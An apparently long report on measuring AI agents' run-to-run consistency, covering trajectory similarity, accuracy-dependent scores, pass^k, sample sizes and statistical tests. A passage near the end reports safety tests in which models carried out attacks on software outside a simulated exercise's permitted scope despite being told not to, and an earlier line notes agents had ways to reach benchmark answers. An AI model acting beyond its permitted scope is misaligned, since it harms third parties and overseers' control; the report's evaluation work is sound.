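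That warning depends on the agent asking for confirmation on some test runs, because an agent that never asks has perfectly consistent trajectories. Checking each run against the rule "ask before buying" would catch both the agent that sometimes asks and the one that never does, and it would accept any order of steps that obeys the rule. In the airline example, this check would pass runs 1 and 2 and reject runs 3 and 4, which the similarity scores could not do. Fixed paths still help when nobody has written down all the rules, because an unusual sequence can prompt a reviewer to look for a problem that no rule covers.

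A company can also keep costs predictable without making the agent take the same steps each time. It can cap the number of steps or tokens in a run, though some runs that would have succeeded with more will then fail.

The main argument for flexibility is that agents meet obstacles. If a search engine returns an error, a good agent tries again or uses another one. It can do this and still be consistent under identical conditions, by responding to the same error in the same way every time. Flexibility conflicts with consistency when the first approach fails and the agent gets another attempt, because repeating the same steps will fail again and varying them may succeed. Rabanser and colleagues accept that exploring several routes may help an agent cope with surprises or find more efficient strategies, and they suggest leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score where such flexibility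 is useful.

Some requests also have several good answers. Four of the tasks in Yagubyan's study were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, sequence similarity averaged 0.79 and argument consistency 0.52, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the clearer tasks. An assistant that reads related emails on one run and only lists the meetings on the next has done something reasonable both times, but a user who relies on the emails might still want it to read them every time.

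Bellibatlu and colleagues separate the orders an agent issues from the steps it takes to reach them, which could settle much of this dispute. When Qwen was sampled at temperature 0.7, its trajectories differed on 19 of the 20 tasks with orders, but the orders differed on only 10. An evaluator could require payments, deletions and messages to be the same on every run while letting searches vary. Searches would need stricter treatment where looking at something is itself a risk, such as when an agent opens the records of a patient it has no reason to see.

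## Are more accurate agents also more consistent?

In the broadest public comparison, the four most accurate agents are also the most consistent. Among the rest, agents that solve about half of their tasks are mostly no more consistent than agents that solve a quarter, because a weak agent fails many tasks every time, which counts as consistent. This makes trends in consistency hard to interpret and affects the best-known claim about them, that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy.

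### Fifteen models in 24 months

The claim comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that have no known errors. Their protocol calls for five runs of each task, at temperature zero where the provider allows it.

They divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent's results, steps and costs repeat. Robustness is whether its accuracy holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules.

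Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

Princeton University's online tracker covers the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

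The researchers note that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that an agent that needs a higher temperature to do its best may be less consistent than their tests suggest. Unlike the other models, the six reasoning models among the 15, which work through a problem at length before answering, kept their providers' default settings. Random sampling may therefore have added variation to some of the strongest models and not to the older ones, although Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero did not make coding agents steadier.

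Faults in the test software can also make agents look consistent. The GAIA scaffold originally lacked a component for reading Excel files, so agents failed every task that included an Excel file. The researchers fixed this and blocked three ways agents could reach the answers.

### Consistency across the leaderboard

The tracker's overall leaderboard averages the two benchmarks. The table groups its 15 agents by accuracy. The last column is an own calculation of the share of each agent's variance that lies within tasks, which removes the effect of accuracy on the score:

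| Accuracy | Agents | Outcome consistency | Within-task share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.37–0.39 |
| 44–53% | 5 | 0.55–0.73 | 0.27–0.45 |
| 62–71% | 3 | 0.69–0.71 | 0.33–0.35 |
| 75–80% | 4 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.20–0.29 |

Outcome consistency is high for the weakest agent, lower for those in the middle and high again for the most accurate, mostly because the score depends on accuracy, as the fourth section explained. The last column suggests a smaller but real difference in consistency, with about a quarter of the variance lying within tasks for the four most accurate agents and about a third for the others. These shares are too low because each task had only a few runs, but they are too low by the same factor for every agent if all had equally many runs.

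The U-shape matters for the claim about trends because it can make consistency look flat while agents improve. Suppose agents improve from 20% accuracy to 80% over two years while their intraclass correlation (ICC) stays at 0.65. Their outcome consistency starts at 0.78, falls to 0.65 when accuracy reaches 50%, and returns to 0.78. A straight line fitted to these scores would be flat, even though the chance of succeeding twice in a row on a task would have risen from 14% to 74%.

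The same effect may explain why consistency mostly rose or fell steadily as GAIA's tasks got harder. This surprised the researchers, who thought it might be lowest on the middle of the three difficulty levels. Harder tasks make an agent less consistent while its accuracy is above 50%, but more consistently wrong once its accuracy is below 50%. Consistency therefore dips in the middle only if accuracy passes through 50% between the easiest and hardest levels.

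### Three agents on the same 26 tasks

Results for single agents show more clearly what a consistency score contains. Three pages of the tracker, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*, give scores on the τ-bench airline tasks. The numbers fit three runs per task, not the five described in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. It is therefore possible to work out how many tasks had mixed results and, within narrow limits, how many each agent always solved (own calculation):

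| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Similarity in order of steps | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Resource consistency | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

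Outcome consistency rose by only 0.07 in two years, but the consistent results changed from mostly failures to mostly successes. Claude 3 Haiku failed 16 or more of the 26 tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 every time. A customer would notice that change far more than the drop from seven tasks with mixed results to five.

Comparing Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-5.5 is also unusually fair, because Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 16 of its 78 runs and GPT-5.5 failed in 16 of its 78. Their accuracies are equally far from 50%, so accuracy gives neither model an advantage in outcome consistency. The outcomes of two runs differed on about 18% of tasks for Claude 3 Haiku and 13% for GPT-5.5, and the models' ICCs were about 0.45 and 0.61, respectively.

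With only 26 tasks, however, the gap could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the share of tasks with mixed results runs from about 14% to 46% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 9% to 38% for GPT-5.5. If one task changed from mixed to unanimous, either model's ICC would move by about 0.08. GPT-5.2's ICC, about 0.68, was higher than GPT-5.5's, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

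Older pages of the tracker use the preprint's formula, which in practice gives the share of tasks on which every run agreed. On the airline tasks, the more accurate agent was again slightly more consistent by this measure. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, which uses the model's highest reasoning setting, was 67.7% accurate, and its runs all agreed on 14 of the 26 tasks. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* was 42.3% accurate, and its runs all agreed on 11 tasks.

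On GAIA, by contrast, a less accurate agent was more consistent. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, which also appears to use the old formula, all runs agreed on 72% of tasks for an agent with 20.0% accuracy, but on only 64% for one with 74.7% accuracy. This supports the finding that weaker models can be more consistent, provided that both agents had the same number of runs. The stronger agent's consistency would still be more useful to most users, because its runs must have succeeded on most of the tasks where they agreed.

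### What the overall reliability score measures

The headline trend uses a single reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is left out of this score because averaging could hide rare disasters. Consistency is itself the average of outcome, step and resource consistency, so outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of the overall score. If an agent's outcome consistency rose from 0.7 to 1, its overall score would rise by only about 0.03.

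The overall score therefore depends mostly on factors other than outcome consistency. The lowest-ranked agent on the leaderboard scores 0.69 and the highest-ranked scores 0.87. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of that difference and outcome consistency for less than 2% (own calculation).

Predictability also depends on accuracy. The score is 1 minus the mean squared gap between the agent's stated confidence and its result, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always claims to be certain therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. Robustness has little room to improve. It compares accuracy under disturbance with ordinary accuracy and cannot exceed 1, and 12 of the 15 agents already kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed.

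Comparing the slopes of accuracy and reliability is also questionable, since reliability starts much closer to its maximum. The highest-ranked agent scores 58 points higher than the lowest-ranked on accuracy but only 18 points higher on reliability. The difference is much smaller relative to the room for improvement, since the top agent's failure rate is 70% lower and its shortfall in reliability is 58% lower. This compares the two ends of a ranking, not the oldest and newest models, but it shows how much reliability's apparent lag depends on the scale.

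A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, raises related doubts about the preprint. The reviewer argues that the right weights depend on the use, since at a bank, an agent that breaks rules may matter far more than one with unpredictable costs. The reviewer also asks whether some metrics are correlated, in which case the overall score counts the same property twice, and notes that both benchmarks are general-purpose. The reviewer still calls reliability's lag behind accuracy the paper's most significant finding and strongly recommends acceptance. The review does not discuss the scores' dependence on accuracy, which is a more serious problem for that finding than the choice of weights.

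In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. They fixed the list before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence it. They also point out that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

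The evidence supports only the claim that an agent's accuracy can rise a lot while the share of tasks on which its result changes between runs stays about the same. Better agents may still repeat their successes more often than worse ones.

### Stronger models in other studies

Two examples from earlier sections fit that narrower claim. Devstral-2 was both more accurate and more consistent than DeepSWE-preview on coding tasks, and Astra solved most of the scientific software tasks and was consistent on them. On computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 ranked in the same order on accuracy and on the chance of solving a task twice more after solving it once.

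More accurate agents are not always more consistent. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on both GAIA and FRAMES, but its ICC was higher only on GAIA.

### Would enough accuracy make consistency irrelevant?

Rabanser and colleagues think developers should measure consistency separately from accuracy unless an agent's accuracy is nearly perfect. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that on realistic benchmarks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. At any lower accuracy, one agent may fail a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks each time.

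If an agent's accuracy is *m*, two runs can disagree on at most 2*m*(1 − *m*) of the tasks. That limit is 32% at 80% accuracy, 18% at 90% and 2% at 99%. The objection therefore becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. At 99%, measuring consistency separately adds little for someone who only wants to know how often a result will change.

How the remaining failures are spread can still matter. Suppose 100 customers each have a different task that they repeat 100 times, and the agent's overall accuracy is 99%. If the agent always fails one task and no others, one customer gets nothing done and 99 have no trouble. If every task fails 1% of the time, each customer has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The company could deal with the first problem by handling one customer's task differently, but that would not help with the second.

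In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues write that reliability stops being an issue at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that act alone where mistakes are serious. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that accuracy in such uses, though this is their judgment rather than a result of their experiments. On a narrow, routine job, a company's agent might already succeed almost every time, even if it solves only 80% of a benchmark designed to be hard.

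### Consistency on longer tasks

An agent's accuracy usually falls as tasks get longer, and its consistency may change too. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They divided the tasks into four equal groups by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, at a temperature of 0.7, for 23,392 completed runs.

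With the simpler scaffold, average accuracy fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the longer ones. The size of the drop varied greatly by type of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software engineering tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length.

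Khanal and colleagues define reliability as the chance that every run succeeds, but their results by task length are for single-run accuracy. They report that a model ranked first on short tasks and fourth on very long ones. Those rankings compare accuracy on different tasks, so they don't measure repeatability.

They also propose a "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance of results on the two longer groups by the variance on the two shorter groups. It was above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest, and they call a high value a sign of capability. But the total variance of pass-or-fail results is simply accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so the two accuracies almost determine the factor (own calculation):

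| Model | Accuracy, shorter → longer tasks | Factor, reported | Factor, from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% → 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% → 81.8% | 2.48 | 2.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% → 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% → 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% → 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On longer tasks, a strong model's variance grows because its accuracy falls toward 50%, while a weak model's shrinks because its accuracy falls toward zero. Khanal and colleagues advise choosing models with both high accuracy on long tasks and a high ratio of long-task to short-task variance. But a model that stayed at 94% accuracy on tasks of every length would be the better choice, even though its ratio would be only 1.

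The paper's claim that agents get worse faster than simple compounding would predict is also doubtful. If a task of 30 minutes to 2 hours is like four short ones in a row, its success rate should be the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, which count as two short ones in the paper, six models did worse than predicted, one of them by a negligible amount. The paper's explanation for the faster decline is that one mistake leads to another. But if a single mistake is enough to fail a task, mistakes that cluster in the same runs leave more runs with none, so clustering alone would raise the success rate.

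The accuracies limit how inconsistent each model can be. For DeepSeek V3, two runs can disagree on at most 13% of the shortest tasks and 32% of the longest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit falls from 38% to 15%. As tasks get longer, a strong agent can therefore be more inconsistent, while a weak one tends to fail consistently. Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times, so calculating agreement separately for each group would show how close the agents come to these limits.

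### What an 80% time horizon means

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, summarizes an agent's ability as a time horizon. The 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance. It is shorter, and readers can easily take it to be the length of task on which the agent is dependable.

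An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour might solve the same 80% of one-hour tasks on every run and always fail the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each one. In the first case, two runs of a task always agree. In the second, they disagree 32% of the time, and the chance of five successes in a row is 33%. The 80% horizon is the same in both cases because it depends on the average success rate at each task length. Khanal and colleagues make the same point about the 50% horizon.

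The gap between the two horizons doesn't settle the matter either. METR fits a curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where a larger *b* means a steeper fall. Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% horizon = *h* × 4^(−1/*b*)

With *b* = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with *b* = 2 it is half. If the two horizons nearly coincide, the agent solves almost everything below a certain length and almost nothing above it, so it must be consistent on all tasks except those close to that length. If they are far apart, the agent may be erratic, or tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, with the agent always solving some and always failing others. To find out which, an evaluator has to run the same tasks several times and compare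 the results task by task.

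## How many runs does it take to measure consistency?

Measuring consistency takes at least two runs of each task. With plenty of tasks, two to four runs of each are usually enough to estimate how often an agent's results change. It takes many more runs to show that one agent is slightly better than another, and about 300 to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens once in a hundred runs.

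### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between running more tasks and running the same tasks more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how this choice affects the precision of an average score. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The score is then uncertain for two reasons: the benchmark could have contained other questions, and the model could have answered the same ones differently. In the terms used for agents,

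variance of the average score = between-task variance / number of tasks + within-task variance / total number of runs

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With a budget of 400 runs, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them, but the first shrinks with every extra task. Running 400 tasks once each therefore gives the best estimate of accuracy. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, and running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

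However, with one run per task, an evaluator can't distinguish agent A, which always solves the same tasks, from agent B, which has a 60% chance on each. To measure consistency, the evaluator has to estimate accuracy less precisely. The table shows how much precision is lost for an agent with 60% accuracy and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.7, whose results differ between two runs on 14.4% of tasks. Standard errors are in percentage points. The last column is this report's own calculation and assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a common model for proportions.

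| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.4 | cannot be estimated |
| 200 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 8 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

On a fixed budget, two runs per task measure disagreement about as precisely as four, and eight are less precise because they leave money for only 50 tasks. More runs can still help an evaluator who has just 100 tasks and cares only about those. The standard error of disagreement on those tasks falls from 3.1 points with two runs per task to 1.7 with four and 1.1 with eight.

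Extra runs improve the estimate of average accuracy less than they improve the estimate of consistency. Compared with one run per task, *k* runs of the same tasks reduce the variance of the average score by the fraction (1 − ICC)(1 − 1/*k*). In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the ICC is one-third. Two runs then remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. With an ICC of 0.7, the most they can remove is 30%.

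Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to save runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions like those in the example. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer it used to favor, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is therefore no more precise than before, and averaging repeated runs no longer improves precision.

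Estimating the ICC precisely takes a fairly large benchmark. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03. By the usual formula, which is only approximate for pass-or-fail results, meeting that target at an ICC of 0.7 takes about 160 tasks with four runs each, or 290 with two. The formula in their paper gives a far smaller error because it shrinks with the number of tasks instead of the square root of that number. For 100 tasks with four runs each, their formula gives 0.0007, while the usual one gives 0.038.

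### Three standard errors for one set of results

Suppose the agent from the table has run 100 tasks four times each. Its between-task variance is 0.168 and its within-task variance 0.072. There are three standard errors that an evaluator might print next to its 60%:

- For a wider population of similar tasks, √(0.168/100 + 0.072/400), or 4.3 points
- For these same 100 tasks, √(0.072/400), or 1.3 points
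- Treating all 400 results as independent, √(0.24/400), or 2.4 points

The last figure is misleading because it is calculated as if there were 400 different tasks, when there are only 100. It is too small for predicting how the agent will do on new tasks and too large for predicting how it will do if the old ones are repeated.

Miller warns against this pooled error. Mustahsan and colleagues report it as the standard error of an agent's accuracy, although elsewhere they advise using each task's average. The pooled error becomes more misleading as the number of runs grows. GPT-5 scored 77.3% on 50 FRAMES questions with 64 runs each. The pooled error for that score is 0.7 points, while the error for a wider population of questions is about 4.2 points (own calculation).

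Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in a simulation. They gave each of 20 tasks a random success probability between 0 and 1 and simulated 20 runs of each. The pooled standard error was 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value of 7.3. When they increased the runs to 100, the pooled error kept shrinking, but the correct one was still limited by having only 20 tasks.

Tasks may also not be fully independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error for one model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. Agent benchmarks have similar groups, such as several bugs from one software project or the same job with two simulated users. A clustered standard error accounts for these groups by treating results within each one as partly repeating each other.

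### How uncertain pass^k is

Pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, is usually harder to estimate than accuracy. The sets of *k* runs that the standard estimate counts overlap, so one failed run spoils many of them at once. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the estimate for a task with success probability *p*:

variance = sum over *r* from 1 to *k* of *q*(*r*) × (*p*^(2*k* − *r*) − *p*^(2*k*))

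Here *q*(*r*) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of *k* runs share exactly *r* runs. With five runs and *k* = 3, two sets share one run with probability 0.3, two runs with probability 0.6 and all three with probability 0.1. If *p* is 0.9, the pass^3 estimate has a variance of 0.112 and a standard error of 0.34. The success rate from the same five runs has a standard error of 0.13. When the estimates are averaged over 100 such tasks, the standard errors fall to 3.4 and 1.3 percentage points. To measure pass^3 as precisely as accuracy, an evaluator would need about six times as many tasks of this kind.

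Running each task more than *k* times also reduces the standard error. If *p* is 0.9, the true pass^8 is 0.43. With exactly eight runs, the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, and its standard error is 0.50. With 16 runs, the standard error falls to 0.31.

These errors apply to a fixed set of tasks. To extend them to a wider population of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu add the variation of *p*^*k* from task to task, as for accuracy.

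In practice *p* is unknown, so the formula uses the observed success rate instead. If every run succeeds, the calculated error is zero, but that does not prove that the agent will always succeed.

### Learning from the other tasks

Bayesian methods avoid an error of zero by combining a task's results with an assumption about which success probabilities are plausible. In a hierarchical version, the assumption comes from the agent's results on the other tasks. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution and an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

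(*c* + *s* × accuracy) / (*n* + *s*), where *s* = (1 − ICC) / ICC

For an agent with 60% accuracy and an ICC of 0.7, *s* is about 0.43, and five successes in five runs raise the estimate to 97%. For agent B, whose ICC is 0, *s* is infinite and the same result leaves the estimate at 60%, which is correct because B's five successes were luck.

Milletarì and Kundu mention that Hariri and colleagues proposed a Bayesian alternative to pass@*k* that gives a range of plausible values for each success probability. The UK's AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a general framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

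The same approach can save runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that reruns tasks only while their results remain uncertain. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* describes the statistical method behind it and reports that the method removed between 57% and 97% of the runs in an evaluation planned as ten runs of each of 200 items. The savings depend on how precise an answer the evaluator wants. An evaluator looking for rare failures should set a strict standard, because a task with a few early successes can seem settled too soon.

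A developer who keeps running two versions until the new one is ahead, rather than until the estimated difference between them is precise, will often find an improvement where there is none.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents run the same tasks, hard tasks lower both scores, so the difference between the scores is more certain than either score. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business work. On its 98 retail tasks, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, with standard errors of 4.1 and 4.2 points. Combining those errors as if the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks would give the gain a standard error of 5.9 points, making the 3.9-point gain look like noise.

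Milletarì and Kundu give the gain a standard error of 0.8 points. Run-to-run variation alone would produce the same figure with 20 runs per task (own calculation), so it applies only to these 98 tasks. But the results for individual tasks suggest that the gain would carry over to similar ones. The trained model did better on 45 tasks, worse on 16 and equally well on 37. If a change in either direction had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

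Two standard tests for paired results suit repeated runs. Suppose an old and a new version of an agent each run ten tasks five times, with these numbers of successes:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New version | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +1 | 0 |

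Accuracy rises from 46% to 76%, and the number of tasks solved every time rises from two to five.

McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for comparing agents, can check whether the rise from two to five could be luck. It uses only the tasks that one version solved every time and the other did not. There are four in the new version's favor (tasks 3, 4, 7 and 8) and one in the old version's (task 2). The test statistic is

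(|4 − 1| − 1)² / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Statistical significance at the 5% level requires a test statistic of at least 3.84, but with so few tasks it is better to calculate the probability exactly. If each of the five tasks were equally likely to favor either version, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5% of the time. A five-to-none split would still occur 6% of the time, so a significant result requires at least six such tasks.

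The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the success counts, which hold more information. It drops the two tasks with no difference and ranks the other eight by the size of the difference, ignoring the sign. The three differences of 1 share the ranks 1, 2 and 3, so each gets a rank of 2. The only negative difference is one of these three, so the negative ranks add up to 2, out of a total of 36. If plus and minus were equally likely for every task, 8 of the 256 possible patterns of signs would be at least this one-sided in either direction. That is a probability of about 3%, so the improvement is statistically significant.

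A significant Wilcoxon result for success counts shows that the new version succeeds more often, but not that it is more consistent. Suppose agents like A and B, which have the same accuracy, each ran 100 tasks five times. The Wilcoxon test would rarely detect a difference between them, but McNemar's test would detect a very large one, since A would solve about 60 tasks in all five runs and B about eight.

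An evaluator can compare consistency directly by calculating the share of pairs of runs that disagree on each task, then applying the Wilcoxon test to those shares. With five runs, the share is 0% if they all agree, 40% if one differs and 60% if they split three to two. In the example, average disagreement falls from 30% with the old version to 16% with the new one. If the two versions were equally consistent, a difference at least this one-sided would still occur by chance 28% of the time, so ten tasks are too few to establish that the new version is more consistent.

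Published rankings seldom include such tests. *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library for them, reanalyzes a public comparison of many models. A third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Detecting a difference of two or three points

Miller recommends calculating beforehand whether an evaluation is large enough to detect the difference of interest, which statisticians call a power analysis. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the question is only which agent does better on a given set of tasks,

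runs per task for each agent = 7.85 × (sum of the two within-task variances) / (number of tasks × difference²)

For two agents, each with a within-task variance of 0.072, on 100 tasks, this gives 13 runs per task to detect a difference of 3 points and 29 to detect 2 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where an agent's total score typically varied by 1.5 points between runs, each agent would need four complete runs to detect a difference of 3 points and nine to detect 2 points.

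Showing that an agent is better on such tasks in general also requires enough tasks. The number depends on how similar the two agents' strengths are. The table assumes that their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, as two versions of one agent might, and that each agent has 60% accuracy and an ICC of 0.7 (own calculation):

| Runs per task | Tasks needed for 3 points | Tasks needed for 2 points |
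|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 3,480 |
| 4 | 610 | 1,370 |
| No limit | 290 | 660 |

A benchmark of 100 tasks is therefore too small to reliably detect a general improvement of 3 points, no matter how many times the agents run it. Comparing less similar agents would require even more tasks.

Differences in consistency are also hard to detect. If an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks four times, the smallest change in disagreement they could reliably detect on those tasks is about 7 percentage points. An agent that starts at 14% disagreement would have to cut it roughly in half for the evaluator to reliably detect the improvement.

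### Failures that rarely happen

An agent that succeeds five times out of five may still fail often. If its failure rate were 45%, it would have a 5% chance of five successes in a row, so at 95% confidence the results are compatible with any failure rate up to 45%. In general, the upper limit after *n* successes and no failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent succeeds in every run, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26% after ten runs and 3% after 100. For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000.

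Tests for dangerous behavior raise the same problem. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the permitted scope of a simulated security exercise. AISI ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a complete attack in 6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29% (6.3% and 29.2% in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

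An evaluator who made ten runs would miss a behavior that occurs in 6.3% of runs about half the time (0.937¹⁰ = 0.52), but would miss one that occurs in 29.2% of runs only 3% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, the evaluator would need 47 runs for the rarer behavior and nine for the more common one.

Souly and colleagues saw no complete attacks by an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. A rate of zero is informative only with an upper bound. Zero in 50 runs, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%, close to the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rates above zero may also be too low, because some runs reached their limit before the model had finished what it was doing.

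The figure of 47 runs assumes that every run has the same 6.3% chance of misbehavior, but the chance can vary greatly between scenarios. In ten scenarios that had most often led to such behavior in early tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 26 of 50 runs. As an extreme case, suppose a model misbehaved on every run of 6.3% of scenarios and never in the others. An evaluator who ran one randomly chosen scenario 47 times would miss the behavior about 94% of the time, while one who ran 47 different scenarios once each would miss it about 5% of the time.

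A search for rare failures should therefore cover as many different tasks as possible. Once a failure turns up, rerunning that task several times can show whether the failure recurs every time or only occasionally.

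## When should consistency change a decision about using an agent?

Consistency matters most when an agent's mistakes take effect before anyone can catch them, or when people give it the same task repeatedly. It matters much less when a dependable check can pick out a good attempt, or when only the total amount of correct work counts. Retries and votes can make up for some inconsistency, but neither helps when an agent keeps making the same mistake.

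### Which measure fits which job

| What the user wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| How much correct work will the agent do in total? | Accuracy |
| Will at least one of several attempts succeed, if a check can find it? | pass@*k* |
| Will the same task succeed every time it comes back? | pass^*k* |
| Will two people with the same request get the same result? | Agreement between runs, alongside accuracy |
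| Which tasks should go to a person instead? | Success rate on each task |

Suppose a company has an agent label 1,000 old documents once each, and every wrong label is equally harmful and can be corrected later. Agent A always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance of success on each one. The company can expect about 600 correct labels from either agent. B's total would typically vary by about 15 labels, which hardly matters. Accuracy is therefore all the company needs to know, unless some mistakes do more harm than others, since A's 400 failures might include every contract.

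pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, suits work with a dependable check, such as code with a thorough set of tests. The failed runs cost only time and computing.

pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, is a better guide for an agent that handles refunds, because every run takes effect. But it describes repeats of the same task. If a customer sends the same request ten times, the chance that all ten succeed is 60% with A and 0.6% with B. If the customer instead sends ten different requests drawn at random, it is 0.6% with either agent, because only accuracy counts.

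Companies may also want agreement for the sake of fairness. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two. If two customers in the same position get different answers, the airline risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit. But agreement doesn't guarantee fairness, since an agent could wrongly deny one kind of refund every time.

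A company can also use consistency by giving the agent's worst tasks to people. If a person who always succeeds takes over the worst four of every ten tasks, the success rate rises from 60% to 100% with agent A, but only to 76% with agent B, because B is equally likely to fail at any task.

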